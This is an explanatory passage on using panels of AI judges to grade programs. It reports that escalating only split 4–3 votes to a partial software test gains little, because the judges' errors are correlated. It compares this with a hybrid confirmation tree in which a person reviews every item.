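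If AI judges' errors are independent, calling a person only when the judges disagree saves the most human time for a given level of accuracy, but the errors usually aren't independent. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* tested a similar procedure in which a partial software test, instead of a person, decided when seven AI judges split 4–3. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%, with tests on only 16% of the programs. Testing the same number of randomly chosen programs raised it only to 82.7%.

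However, 370 of the panel's 569 errors were on programs where at least five judges agreed. A perfect reviewer who saw only the 4–3 splits would have raised accuracy to at most 88.6%, barely above the best single judge. Sending the reviewer every program on which the judges weren't unanimous would have included more errors, but the reviewer would have had to check 71% of all the programs.

The hybrid confirmation tree avoids some of this problem because a person judges every item independently of the AI and can disagree when the AI makes a mistake that other models would share. It needs more human reviews than any other arrangement in the table, so it suits medical scans better than routine code changes, which already outnumber the people available to review them.
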